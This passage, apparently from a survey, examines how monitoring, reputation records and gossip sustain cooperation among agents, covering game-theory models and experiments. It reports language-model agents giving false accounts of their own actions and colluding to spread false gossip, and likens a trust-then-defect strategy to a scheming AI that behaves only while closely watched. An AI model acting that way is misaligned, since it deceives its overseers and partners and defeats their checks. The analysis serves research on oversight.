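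Under a threshold strategy, an agent volunteers to check only when it has fewer than k tokens. An agent with few tokens volunteers because it may otherwise be unable to post when its turn comes, while one with plenty can avoid the effort. Alechina and colleagues prove that this is an approximate equilibrium. For any gain, however small, there is a threshold at which no agent can gain more than that by switching strategies, provided the agents are patient and numerous enough. The population must be large because each agent has to predict how many others will volunteer, and the distribution of tokens is steadier in a large population. In simulations with 1,000 agents, two tokens per agent and a threshold of five, the distribution stayed close to the prediction for a million rounds. With 100 agents, it strayed about ten times as far.

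Every post gets checked in this equilibrium. In another, every agent's threshold is zero, so nobody checks and everybody posts freely. Alechina and colleagues suggest that the system's operator announce the first equilibrium and ask agents to follow it.

When agents break the rules on purpose, perfect enforcement is impossible because, as in the inspection game, nobody checks when there is nothing to find. Suppose a good post is worth 1 to the agent and a bad post that gets through is worth κ > 1. The system calls for checks on a fraction 1 − 1/κ of posts, choosing which ones after the agent submits its content. A bad post then gets through with probability 1/κ, so on average it is worth the same as a good one. The designer first chooses what violation rate to tolerate, then sets the reward to match. If the tolerated rate is 1% of posts, the reward for finding a violation is 100 tokens. The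 system checks more often when violations exceed 1% and less often when they fall below it.

Fines would be useless against an agent that can leave and return under another name. Under this scheme, the agent gains nothing by leaving, because newcomers start without tokens and must usually check other agents' posts before they can make their own. However, the scheme covers only rules against single actions, not rules about sequences of actions. It also needs an accurate record of which tokens each agent holds. All agents keep this record, and the system stops if they disagree, so one malicious agent could halt it by lying. Alechina and colleagues propose using established methods for reaching agreement among partly faulty computers, which work without further safeguards if fewer than a third of the agents are malicious.

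### Monitors with a good name to lose

Villages in rural Japan once hired detectives to find and fine people who overused communal forests, because overuse was tempting and hard to spot. A detective who took bribes or imposed unfair fines was likely to be noticed and to lose a hard-earned reputation. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2024) use this case in *The social leverage effect* to argue that even a weak concern for reputation can support demanding forms of cooperation if people apply it to the monitors.

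In their model, an agent spends some rounds in a trust game, where a stranger may trust it and it then chooses whether to repay the trust or cheat. In other rounds, it can contribute to an institution that fines cheats and monitors the trust games more closely. Later strangers sometimes learn what the agent did in the previous round and use this to decide whether to trust it. In the worked example, they learn what it did in 25% of trust games and 75% of contribution rounds, and contributing reduces the agent's payoff by a third as much as repaying trust does.

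Suppose half of all rounds are trust games, in which repaying trust lowers an agent's payoff by 0.5 and being trusted raises it by 2. Repaying raises the agent's expected payoff in the next round by at most 0.25 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.25, so no agent repays, however patient it is. Contributing lowers an agent's payoff by 0.17 but raises its expected payoff in the next round by up to 0.75, so all but the least patient agents contribute.

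If the institution produces three units of fines from each unit contributed, and two-thirds of agents contribute, it can fine each cheat 0.33. Repaying trust then earns only 0.17 less than cheating. In the most favourable case, where strangers never trust an agent they know nothing about, agents with a discount factor of at least 0.8 will repay. Strangers must also have reason to trust an agent that they have only seen contribute, which with these numbers requires at least half the contributors to be patient enough to repay.

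How much an institution helps depends heavily on its efficiency. Lie-Panis and colleagues find that an institution that turns each unit into three can sustain some cooperation even when repaying trust costs three times as much as reputation alone can support, but one that turns each unit into a third of a unit has hardly any effect. If agents are very patient and cooperation is easy anyway, the institution leaves them up to 1% worse off.

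The argument's weak point is the claim that monitors are easier to watch than members. Lie-Panis and colleagues argue that misconduct is easier to spot among a few specialists, but they assume this in their model rather than derive it. The claim seems right for extortion, where the victim knows what happened, but doubtful for idleness, which would probably stay hidden unless the group planted deviations for monitors to find.

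### Free-riding on what the monitor finds

A monitor that sells information may struggle to get paid, because information is expensive to collect but almost free to copy. The banker in Diamond's model avoids this problem by making its money from loans instead of selling information. It uses what it learns to decide how much repayment to accept from a borrower.

Sanktjohanser's monitor makes its announcements publicly, so firms that haven't paid can hear them too. It gets firms to pay by reporting non-payers as cheats. This stops free-riding, but because the firms can't verify the reports, the monitor could also use them for extortion.

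Nakamura and Dieckmann assume that only clients see the ratings. Among software agents, one client could buy a rating and immediately pass it to a thousand others. The monitors would then lose most of their income, even though their ratings would be as useful as before.

The token scheme pays agents for finding violations and requires a token from every agent that posts, so the benefit of a clean website isn't free. Agents that have reached the threshold leave the checking to others, but only until they have spent some tokens. In the model of Lie-Panis and colleagues, an agent that contributes nothing risks its reputation. This threat works only because strangers learn at no cost who contributed.

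### Capture by those who pay

Bribery is a harder problem for a monitor paid by fees. Sanktjohanser's monitor earns the same whatever it announces, because the firms pay their fees even while they punish each other. It therefore has no reason of its own to lie, but any bribe would be enough to buy its silence. When g = 1, a firm gains 1 by defecting and could offer the monitor half of that. The model rules out such payments. A monitor that took bribes regularly would presumably destroy the cartel that pays it, but taking a single bribe does the monitor no harm.

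A banker usually has their own money at stake, because every dollar a borrower holds back reduces the banker's profit. The exception is when the bank is close to failure. Suppose one of Diamond's two loans has gone bad. If the other firm repays the $1,188,750 it owes, the bank survives and the banker keeps $1,250. The firm could instead give the banker $10,000 to accept a false claim that it too has only $1 million. The firm would save $178,750, the bank would fail, and the depositors would bear the loss. Diamond suggests that depositors might guard against this by having the borrowers' assets liquidated whenever the bank fails, which would also hurt borrowers who were just unlucky.

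A monitor that depends on its clients' votes could sell a defector a good rating. Nakamura and Dieckmann mention this danger but don't model it. The damage from one false rating would be spread over all the clients who might meet that defector, so the votes would hardly change unless the monitor sold many such ratings.

The token scheme resists bribery better, because the reward for a find can be worth more to the checker than the violation is to the poster. With κ = 2 and a tolerated violation rate of 1%, a poster gains at most 2 by getting a bad post through. A checker who took the bribe would give up 100 tokens, which would spare it roughly 100 later checks. If the effort of each check is 0.1, the reward is worth about 10 and the poster can't match it. If the effort is only 0.01, the reward is worth about 1 and the poster could offer more, so the designer would have to raise the number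 of tokens per find. Alechina and colleagues also consider agents that plant violations for their friends to find. Random selection makes this pointless, since a member of such a group is as likely to have to pay the reward as to collect it.

Making bribes public doesn't always help. *Why Anti-Corruption Strategies May Backfire* (Nautilus) describes experiments in which group members could bribe the leader who punished low contributors. Under full transparency, everyone saw each member's contributions and bribes and the leader's response. Anti-corruption measures raised contributions if the leader had strong powers to punish or the group had a lot to gain from cooperating. In poor groups with weak leaders, full transparency had no effect.

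## Reputation records and gossip in place of direct observation

The victim of a defection usually learns of it without having to monitor anyone. If victims pass on what happened, later partners can refuse to help the defector, and the group may need no director, enforcer or hired monitor. In a reputation equilibrium, a stable arrangement of this kind, agents cooperate because later partners will treat them according to a shared record or gossip about their past. Observation then takes little effort, but somebody has to make the reports, and the group needs a rule for judging the reported behavior.

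### The donation game

The standard model is the donation game. Two strangers meet, and one, the donor, can give up c to provide the other with a larger benefit b. They never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each agent alternates between donor and recipient, with a new partner each time, and sets c = 1 and b = 5.

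Suppose a public record shows every past action, and everyone gives until somebody refuses, after which nobody gives again. A donor that gives today can expect

−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c)/(1 − δ²).

A donor that refuses gets 0 now and 0 in every later period. Giving is therefore at least as good when

**δ ≥ c/b**.

The gift an agent receives next period must make up for the one it gives today. With c = 1 and b = 5, a discount factor of 0.2 is enough. If roles were random each period, a donor might wait several periods to receive a gift, and the threshold would rise to 2c/(b + c), which is 1/3 with these values.

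Now suppose that only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did. The recipient will never meet the donor again, and the donor's later partners don't know what it did, so its choice doesn't affect how it is treated later. Every donor therefore refuses, because giving would only lose it c.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that universal refusal is the only equilibrium in this case. Their proof overlooks contagion, but the conclusion still holds in large groups. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, point out that agents who know only their own encounters can't sustain cooperation when the population is large relative to their patience.

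### Why a list of defectors is not enough

Ending all cooperation after one refusal is drastic, and a group would rather punish only the agent that refused. The obvious way to do this is to give to agents with a clean record and refuse everyone else.

Suppose A has refused to help somebody and now meets B, who is the donor. If B refuses A, as the rule requires, B's own record will show a refusal and later donors will refuse B. If B gives, it loses 1 but keeps a clean record, which at δ = 0.9 is worth about 19 to it. B therefore helps A, and so does every later donor. Because A's refusal goes unpunished, the record does not deter agents from refusing.

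Zhu and colleagues' proof for gossip is flawed because donors must refuse anyone whom a recipient has reported for refusing, and recipients must report every refusal, including justified ones. Going back to the drastic rule, under which a report ends all cooperation, doesn't help, because a recipient then does better to keep quiet about a refusal. Their threshold of c/b still holds, but only if an agent's reputation depends on whom it refused.

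The simplest assessment rule is image scoring, which Nowak and Sigmund proposed in 1998. It counts an agent's gifts and refusals and ignores who the recipients were. Standing rules also consider the recipient's reputation, so an agent loses its good standing by refusing a recipient in good standing, but not by refusing one in bad standing. B can therefore turn A away, save 1 and keep its reputation. This difference between the rules also explains why cooperation collapsed when Nakamura and Dieckmann's voted monitors used simple scoring.

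Standing rules need more information, though. To tell whether B was justified in refusing A, an observer must know A's standing at the time. That depends on the standing of the agent that A had refused, and so on back through the history. A group can avoid this search by storing a label for each agent's current standing and updating it after every encounter, but then everyone has to trust the label.

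### Which records support cooperation

Clark and colleagues worked out how much a record must contain. In their model, members of a very large population meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each sees only its partner's record, which may contain errors. Members leave at random and newcomers replace them. Clark and colleagues ask whether almost everyone can cooperate when members stay for a long time and errors are rare.

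The answer depends on how much a player gains by defecting against a cooperator (g) and how much it saves by defecting against a defector (l), on a scale where mutual cooperation earns 1 and mutual defection earns 0.

If records include both what a player did and what its partners did to it, cooperation is possible in every prisoner's dilemma. Players start in good standing. A pair cooperates if both players are in good standing and defects otherwise. A player keeps its good standing as long as its record contains only mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The record doesn't need to include the partners' own histories, because a partner in bad standing reveals its standing by always defecting. In the one-sided donation game, the recipient takes no action, so the record has to note its standing directly. A player that cooperates with a defector also loses its good standing, but that should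 happen only after a mistake or a deviation.

Records of a player's own actions are much less useful, because the penalty for defecting is the same whoever the partner was. If g is at least as large as l, a player that is willing to cooperate with a cooperator is also willing to cooperate with a defector. Each player then treats all partners alike, so a good record earns no reward and players have no reason to build one. Clark and colleagues prove that in this case permanent defection is the only strict equilibrium, meaning one in which every player strictly prefers its prescribed action to any alternative.

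This rules out some important cases, including games in which two agents can each give to the other at the same time. Giving lowers an agent's payoff by c whatever the other does, so g equals l. It also rules out the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, where g is 1 and l is 1/2. The economist Satoru Takahashi had earlier constructed cooperative equilibria with own-action records, but in games like these they can work only if players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so they are as delicate as random mutual checking.

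If g is smaller than l, own-action records can support cooperation when g is below 1 or l exceeds g + g². With g = 1.5, for example, l must be more than 3.75. This assumes that partners never settle for an outcome when both would prefer another stable one. Once g reaches 1, cooperation also depends on players who cooperate even with known defectors, whom Clark and colleagues call supercooperators. In their construction, these players are one recorded defection away from permanently losing their good reputation. Because they avoid that last defection, fewer players become permanent defectors, and the others less often have to defect in response.

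An easier remedy is to let players decline to deal with a partner, provided both then earn less than they would from cooperation. A record of each player's own actions is then enough to sustain cooperation. Nobody is tempted to decline a partner who would cooperate, so the group can ignore refusals and penalise only cheating. For software agents, this suggests that a log should distinguish an agent that turned down a job from one that accepted it and skipped a step.

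### When reporting costs something

These models assume that the records exist. *Endogenous Monitoring through Gossiping in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Kamei and Nesterov, 2020) left it to 360 students to create them. The students played in groups of eight, with a random partner they could not identify each round and a 95% chance of another round. Each earned 25 points if both cooperated and 10 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 30 and its partner 5. This is a donation game in both directions, in which each player can give up 5 points to give the other 20.

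After each round, subjects in four of the five conditions could report what their partner had done. The software allowed only true reports. A report was either free or cost one point, about two-thirds of a penny. It went either to the partner's next opponent alone or into a record that all the partner's later opponents could see.

| Reporting | Opportunities to report that subjects used | Cooperation in the first round |
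|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47% |
| Free, next opponent only | 72% | 68% |
| Free, lasting record | 78% | 72% |
| One point, next opponent only | 21% | No significant gain over no reporting |
| One point, lasting record | 28% | 66% |

Cooperation declined as the rounds went on. Over all rounds it averaged 35% without reporting, 50% with free reports to the next opponent and 58% with a free lasting record.

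A charge of one point, a fifth of what a player gained by defecting, deterred most people from reporting. This is second-order free-riding again, because the reporter pays while the benefit goes mainly to strangers who will meet the partner later. Kamei and Nesterov estimate that about half the subjects never reported when it cost a point, compared with roughly a tenth when it was free. The people most willing to pay were cooperators whose partner had just cheated them. With a lasting record, these cooperators reported 56% of the time, while defectors reported less than a fifth of the time. Kamei and Nesterov suggest that many cooperators acted out of resentment at the unequal outcome, which a payoff-maximising program would not feel. Information also becomes scarcer as cooperation declines, because fewer cooperators are left to supply it.

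A lasting record helped because occasional reports add up. If 28% of actions lead to a report, about four players in five have at least one report on record after five rounds. When a report reaches only the next opponent, that opponent knows nothing about the partner nearly four times in five. Subjects needed practice to benefit, and only in the second half of the experiment was cooperation significantly higher than without reporting. By then they had also learned to report good behaviour. Cooperators reported fellow cooperators about a fifth to a quarter of the time in the first rounds of the early games, and more than half the time later.

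The lasting record contained only players' own actions, and g equals l in this game, so on Clark and colleagues' analysis the record should not have supported cooperation in a strict equilibrium. Subjects may have cooperated anyway partly because groups of eight are small enough for contagion to matter. Many also followed the record. Under free reporting, 47% fitted a strategy of cooperating with anyone who had cooperated in at least half of the recorded rounds, apparently regardless of whether a past defection had been justified.

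### Players who can erase their records

An online seller may persuade an unhappy customer to withdraw a review, and an AI agent that supplies its own references can leave out the bad ones. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2025) studies a large population in which players can delete any signals their past actions produced. New partners see the remaining signals, but not how long the player has been in the population.

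Pei proves that such players almost never cooperate if they live long enough, even though they can't invent good signals and have to earn them.

A player can always delete whatever today's interaction added to its record and show tomorrow's partner the same record as before, so its prospects never get worse. It cooperates only if doing so improves its prospects enough to outweigh the sacrifice, and prospects can't keep improving forever.

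Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, and measure a player's prospects as an average payoff per period. This average lies between 1, which a player can always secure, and 5. Cooperating costs at least 1 today, so it must raise the average by at least (1−δ)/δ, or 0.11 at δ = 0.9. The average can rise by that much at most

4 × δ/(1−δ) = 36

times. The player can therefore be expected to cooperate in no more than 36 periods of its life. If it values next period at 0.9 and lives for 1,000 periods on average, Pei's formula limits cooperation to about 3.5% of encounters. Over 10,000 periods the limit is below 0.4%. Greater patience raises the limit on the number of periods, but a sufficiently long life still makes it negligible.

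Very short-lived players don't cooperate either, because they have too little time to benefit from a good record. Players with intermediate lifespans sometimes can. In Pei's equilibrium, players without a good signal are juniors, and those with at least one are seniors. Juniors always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other, while seniors always defect. Juniors cooperate to earn a good signal, so that other juniors will later cooperate with them. If players live too long, there are too few juniors for seniors to meet one often, so becoming a senior is no longer worth the effort.

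Juniors must also be willing to cooperate with seniors who are certain to defect. Pei's construction therefore requires the temptation to defect against a cooperator (g) to be larger than the temptation to defect against a defector (l). The condition is reversed for records of a player's own actions that nobody can alter. In the two-way donation game, where g equals l, players who can erase signals never cooperate, whatever their lifespan, at least in equilibria that survive small private differences in payoffs.

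Pei also considers a platform that wipes some records at random. A player whose record is wiped is in effect a new player, so wiping 10% of records each period cuts a player's expected lifespan from 1,000 periods to about ten. The result for very long-lived players may then no longer apply. A more direct solution is to keep the records where the agents can't edit them.

### Gossip among language models

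Zhu and colleagues tested whether language models would build reputations through gossip. In their main experiment, nine agents running the same model each met every other agent once, for a total of 36 meetings. Each agent had four chances to give. The prompts described each agent as self-interested, rational and far-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.99, but contained no instructions to cooperate or track reputations.

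After each meeting, the recipient had to write a public message of up to 150 words about the donor. It chose one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. All messages went into a permanent log under the agents' names. Before deciding, donors read the log and their own past experience and reflections. The comparison condition had no messages.

The experiments covered eight setups, all based on models from 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek-V3.1 appears twice because it can run with or without extended reasoning. The table gives the share of donors that gave, averaged over five runs.

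| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip plus donors' own reports | One-digit reports with an agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 94% | 99% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 22% | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 73% | 100% |
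| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 15% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 71% | 47% |

Gossip raised cooperation for every model, but only some of them responded to incentives as the theory predicts. DeepSeek with reasoning and o4-mini gave when gossip made it worthwhile and almost never when there was a known last round. Their giving also fit the threshold of c/b = 0.2 for the discount factor. When the prompt set the discount factor at 0.1, they gave 0% and 1% of the time, respectively, and at 0.5 they gave 80% and 97% of the time. GPT-4o Mini almost always gave in all these cases, even when giving was a mistake, so its high score is weak evidence about the effect of reputation.

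Gemini was the weakest with ordinary gossip. In one example it refused to give because it would never meet the recipient again, but it did not account for the message the recipient was about to publish. The averages for Gemini and Qwen have standard errors of more than 20 percentage points, so individual runs must have ended very differently, as expected when everyone giving and everyone refusing are both equilibria.

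In a version where both partners could give at the same time, Gemini cooperated 23% of the time and LLaMA 17%, even with gossip. In an investment game, Kimi agents invested nothing with or without gossip, and Gemini agents invested about 1% of their resources without gossip and nothing with it. The clearest success was in a simulated market, where sellers running DeepSeek with reasoning offered high quality 99% of the time with reviews and 11% without them.

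The main runs included a hint on how to reason about equilibria. Without it, the strongest reasoners hardly changed, but LLaMA fell from 94% to 58% and Kimi from 73% to 46%, while Gemini rose from 60% to 91%.

Zhu and colleagues argue that written gossip works better than a bare signal because it carries judgements as well as facts, but their results support this only for the weaker models. When recipients could send only a 1 or a 0 and nobody had said what these meant, o4-mini's cooperation fell to 20%. Once all agents knew that 1 meant approval, its cooperation returned to 99%, and both versions of DeepSeek reached 100%. For capable agents, an agreed code seems to work as well as 150 words of gossip, and it takes much less computation to read. Every agent in these experiments received the entire log, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge would not scale to large populations. They suggest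 retrieving only the messages about the current partner.

These experiments also required the models to gossip and charged them nothing for it, so they did not test whether the models would pay to gossip. Kamei and Nesterov's human subjects stopped reporting most of what they saw when reporting cost them a fraction of a penny.

### What keeps a gossiper truthful

Clark and colleagues argue that a reporter has no reason to lie about a partner's behaviour if the report affects only the partner's reputation, and Zhu and colleagues rely on this argument in their proof. This is a weak guarantee of honesty, because the reporter has no reason to tell the truth either. A donor that has just kept its 1 could offer the recipient half of it for a good report, and both would gain. A recipient could also demand payment for not lying, and at δ = 0.9 a donor with about 19 at stake might well pay.

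The guarantee no longer holds when reports affect the reporter's own reputation. Under the richer records that Clark and colleagues recommend, mutual defection leaves both players in good standing. A player that has cheated a cooperator can therefore claim that the partner defected too. The partner will deny it, and since nobody else was there, the group again has two conflicting accounts and may have to punish both players. Clark and colleagues leave open how a society could collect this information honestly.

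Harsh punishment can also encourage players to conceal defections. Pei cites work by Ali and Miller on players who choose what to reveal about their previous partners. Because players have reasons to hide past defections, groups that eventually forgive a defector can sustain more cooperation than groups that exclude it for ever.

People seem to be more honest than these incentives require. Kamei and Nesterov cite an experiment by Fonseca and Peters in which subjects could lie, but most of their gossip was true. The language models were less reliable. One Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and one Qwen agent accused a generous donor of defecting. Neither agent had an obvious motive to lie, so these look like errors, but a mistaken accusation does as much harm as a deliberate one.

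When Zhu and colleagues let donors describe their own actions too, Qwen agents never gave, and they told the truth only 36% of the time. One Qwen agent explained that later donors would have no history, so they would not know whether to believe it or the recipient. LLaMA agents told the truth 15% of the time. DeepSeek with reasoning always gave and always told the truth.

In another test, two agents always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of the other agents. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two attackers, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and gave less to agents that kept defecting. But this was a fairly easy case, because there were only two liars among many honest witnesses. A group could also test its gossipers as it would test a director, by secretly ordering some donors to refuse and checking what the recipients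 report.

### Fresh identities

An agent that can return under a new name can erase its record. If the group treats newcomers as well as members in good standing, a donor can refuse to help, change its name and receive help in the next period. Reputation then no longer deters agents from refusing.

An established group can prevent this by helping only agents that have already given. A donor that refuses and comes back under a new name saves c today but misses a gift of b next period. Giving is better if δb ≥ c, the same condition as before. Members must be able to refuse newcomers without losing their own standing, so a count of refusals is again not enough.

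This protection disadvantages honest newcomers. A newcomer that stays for ten encounters would normally receive five gifts, but it loses one of them if its first turn is to receive. The token scheme of Alechina and colleagues imposes a similar loss on newcomers.

Zhu and colleagues gave their agents fixed names and admitted no newcomers, so their results don't show how language models would cope with name changes or new arrivals. An agent with several names could also praise itself, or report gifts between its identities that never happened. Pei also models this case, using players who can add signals to their records. If the genuine signals are at all noisy, such players almost never cooperate when they live long enough, just like players who can erase signals.

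## Checking a partner less once it has proved cooperative

An agent that works with the same partner many times can judge it from experience, without gossip. If the partner has cooperated so far, the agent can save effort by checking it less often. Perret, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, define trust as this reduction in monitoring. Game theorists had mostly measured trust by how much people cooperate, which made it impossible to ask whether trust leads to cooperation. Under the new definition, an agent that cooperates in every round but also checks its partner in every round does not trust it.

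People seem to trust in this sense. Perret and colleagues cite *Trust, but verify?* (Goeschl and Jarke, 2017), a laboratory experiment in which subjects monitored less when they had to pay for it, and less often in later rounds.

### The rule for trusting

The strategy that Perret and colleagues study builds on tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the partner did in the previous one. An agent that follows it, a truster for short, goes through these steps:

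1. It plays tit-for-tat and pays the monitoring cost in every round to find out what its partner did.
2. It counts the partner's cooperative actions and subtracts the defections. When the result reaches three, it trusts the partner.
3. From then on it cooperates in every round and checks the partner with probability 1/4.
4. If a check reveals a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat and checks in every round until the game ends. It never trusts that partner again.

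A truster checks a reliable partner about 15 times in 50 rounds, while tit-for-tat checks every round. The partner can't tell which rounds the truster will check, as in the segment-based scheme of random checks. But the truster follows a fixed rule, so nobody has to compensate it for checking.

### What watching costs tit-for-tat

Trusters compete with four other strategies. Two of them, always cooperate and always defect, never check anything. The third is tit-for-tat. The fourth, which we call the exploiter, behaves like a truster until it has seen enough cooperation to trust its partner, then defects in every remaining round.

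The model has 100 agents, which meet in random pairs for 50 rounds on average. From time to time, an agent compares its payoff with another's and may copy the other's strategy. Payoffs influence copying only weakly. The chance of copying is 50% if the other agent earns the same and 52.5% if it earns 1 more per round. Very rarely, an agent switches to a random strategy. Perret and colleagues calculate the share of time the population spends with each strategy.

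Han, Perret and Powers (2020) had already studied these strategies in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, using a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while its partner loses 1. If each check lowers the checker's payoff by 0.25, the model's formulas give the following average payoffs per round.

| Strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against a truster | Against an exploiter | Against always defect |
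|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.88 | −1.00 |
| Truster | 0.93 | 0.93 | −0.25 | −0.27 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.21 | −0.27 |
| Exploiter | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.05 | −0.27 |
| Always defect | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Tit-for-tat loses a quarter of the gains from cooperation to monitoring, while a truster loses only 7%. Against an agent that always defects, however, a truster never comes to trust its partner, so it keeps checking and saves nothing. The cost of this checking makes it hard for either strategy to get started among defectors. When monitoring is free, tit-for-tat players earn more than defectors once they make up about 2% of the population. At a monitoring cost of 0.25, that threshold is 28% for tit-for-tat players and 23% for trusters.

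Perret and colleagues find that this cost sharply reduces how often tit-for-tat appears, in the prisoner's dilemma and in two milder games. In the snowdrift game, an agent does best to defect if its partner cooperates and to cooperate if its partner defects. In the stag hunt, an agent does best to match its partner, and cooperating alone is risky. Tit-for-tat almost disappears from many stag hunts, but cooperation falls less there than in the prisoner's dilemma because most of it comes from agents that always cooperate and so avoid the cost of monitoring.

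### When trust spreads and when it helps

In the prisoner's dilemma, Han and colleagues found that trusters are the most common type when a check costs no more than about 0.3. Above that, most agents always defect. But adding trusters and exploiters to the other three strategies raises cooperation even when a check costs about as much as cooperating does.

Trusters are common in both of the milder games, but they add little cooperation there if nobody makes mistakes. In a stag hunt, reciprocal strategies are useful mainly for starting cooperation. After that, agents that always cooperate can take over and skip the checks.

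Mistakes make trust more valuable. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and cooperation breaks down. A truster overlooks three out of four slips by a partner it trusts, so if the partner slips in 2% of rounds, the truster notices a slip about once every 200 rounds. Perret and colleagues find that trust raises cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma most at error rates of 2% to 3%, and that it also helps in stag hunts when players make mistakes. The benefit persists at error rates up to 10%, although mistakes also make defectors more common.

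How well trusters do also depends on the stakes. Han and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs by a constant while keeping the cost of a check fixed. In games of about 20 rounds, agents that always defect were the most common type when the stakes were a tenth of normal, because checking cost too much relative to what cooperation was worth. Trusters did best at medium stakes. When the stakes were a thousand times normal, exploiters took over, because they gained more from a few rounds of cheating than the rest of a short game could offset. In longer games, trusters held on at high stakes as well.

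The stakes stay the same throughout each game, which probably makes trusting a partner look safer than it is in practice. A real partner could behave well on many small jobs and cheat on the first large one. An agent that relaxes its checks would be wise to consider the size of the job as well as the partner's record when deciding when to look.

### Partners who defect once they are trusted

Occasional checks limit what an exploiter can gain. If a truster has a one in four chance of checking each round, an exploiter cheats it for four rounds on average and collects about 8. If the exploiter had kept cooperating, it would have earned 47 over the rest of the game. A lone exploiter among trusters therefore earns less than they do. According to the formulas, it would earn more only if they checked in fewer than about 3.5% of rounds.

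That makes rare checks look safer than they are. Exploiters may become more common by chance, and trusters then do worse because they meet more of them. If trusters check a quarter of the time, exploiters do better than trusters only when they outnumber them by more than two to one, but if trusters check in 4% of rounds, exploiters need to be only about 12% of the population. This fits Perret and colleagues' finding that the same change reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, although it increased cooperation in the two games where defection is less tempting.

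An intermediate rate of checking therefore works best, as Han and colleagues also found. Checking too often wastes effort, and checking too rarely lets exploiters thrive. If monitoring takes little effort and trusters hardly ever check, agents cooperate less than they would if nobody could trust, because tit-for-tat would then have kept the exploiters out.

The model puts trusters at an unrealistic disadvantage by giving the exploiter the same threshold of three, so the exploiter knows exactly when to start cheating. Han and colleagues point out that a real exploiter would have to discover the threshold, and that trusters should keep it secret. An AI agent may not be able to keep it secret if others can read its code or test copies of it.

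Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter to a scheming AI system, one that behaves well while its developers watch it closely and pursues other goals once they relax. They suggest setting the model's payoffs to match experiments on controlling such systems, but have not done so. The comparison is limited because a truster's check always reveals a defection, whereas a scheming system would presumably try to hide one.

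### Close partners and strangers

Many agents see the work of a few regular partners but also deal with far more strangers. *A model of local and global reciprocity* (Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues, 2026) divides a large population into small neighbourhoods. In each round, an agent plays the donation game once as donor and once as recipient, with either a neighbour or a stranger. It remembers what each neighbour last did inside the neighbourhood but knows strangers only by their public reputations. The model has no monitoring cost, but memory limits direct observation.

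Kawakatsu and colleagues combine direct experience with reputations based on image scoring. Their agents play tit-for-tat with neighbours and help only strangers with a good reputation. A reputation equilibrium is hard to sustain with image scoring alone, because this rule also lowers an agent's reputation for justified refusals to help.

If most games are with strangers, agents that always cooperate can displace this strategy, and if most games are with neighbours, agents that always defect can. Between the two there may be a range in which neither can. For neighbourhoods of two, such a range exists when

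b/c > 1 / ((1 − 2α)(1 − e)),

where b and c are again the benefit and cost of a gift, α is the chance of a wrong reputation and e is the chance that an agent fails to help by accident. With b = 3, c = 1 and both error rates at 10%, the right-hand side is 1.39. The model's equations then put the range at roughly 42% to 54% of games with neighbours. The range is harder to achieve in larger neighbourhoods and can disappear altogether.

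But a strategy can resist invaders without producing much cooperation. With the same numbers and half of all games between neighbours, the equations imply that agents help only 7% of the time. One accidental refusal starts retaliation between neighbours that never ends, because nobody in this model helps by accident. The refusals then ruin both neighbours' reputations among strangers.

Forgiveness solves most of this problem. By the same equations, cooperation at error rates of 1.25% rises from about 1% to 95% if agents refuse to help a neighbour only when its last action and its reputation are both bad. Kawakatsu and colleagues show that, at these error rates, this strategy can also keep out both kinds of invader, given a suitable mix of games. When the two kinds of information conflict, overlooking a neighbour's last defection usually does more good than overlooking a bad reputation.

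Frequent errors make forgiveness riskier. At an error rate of 20%, an agent that always defects sometimes gets a good reputation by mistake, and a forgiving neighbour then helps it. This lets defectors invade when neighbourhoods have two agents, but not when they have three, because the two forgiving neighbours also help each other and so earn more than the defector.

### How much an evolutionary result proves

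Ben-Porath and Kahneman's random checks form an equilibrium, so no agent can gain by any deviation. The truster's success is a weaker result, because it was shown only against four particular rivals and under one copying process.

A population of trusters isn't an equilibrium even if agents can choose only from that list, because an agent that always cooperates earns 1 per round among trusters, who earn 0.93. By the model's formulas, a single such agent has a 1.4% chance of eventually taking over a population of trusters, compared with 1% for a newcomer with no advantage and 2.7% for the same agent among tit-for-tat players. Once everyone always cooperates, a single defector has about a 10% chance of taking over. Cooperation therefore still declines with trusters, but more slowly than with tit-for-tat players.

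Strategies outside the list can do better still. For example, an agent could cooperate in every round except the fourth, just after a truster has begun to trust it. It gains 1 from that defection. One time in four the truster notices and retaliates once, which lowers the agent's payoff by 2, and then both go back to cooperating. The agent therefore nets 0.5 on average. To deter it, the truster would have to check at least half the time or punish for longer, and longer punishments would make accidental defections more harmful.

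The local and global model has a similar gap, which Kawakatsu and colleagues acknowledge. In their example with half of all games between neighbours, an agent that switched to always cooperating would earn about 1.42 per round by the model's equations, while its one neighbour would earn 1.52 and everyone else 0.14. The switch doesn't spread, because agents in the model copy only their neighbours and the switcher's neighbour earns more than the switcher, but agents that could work out their own best strategy would switch anyway.

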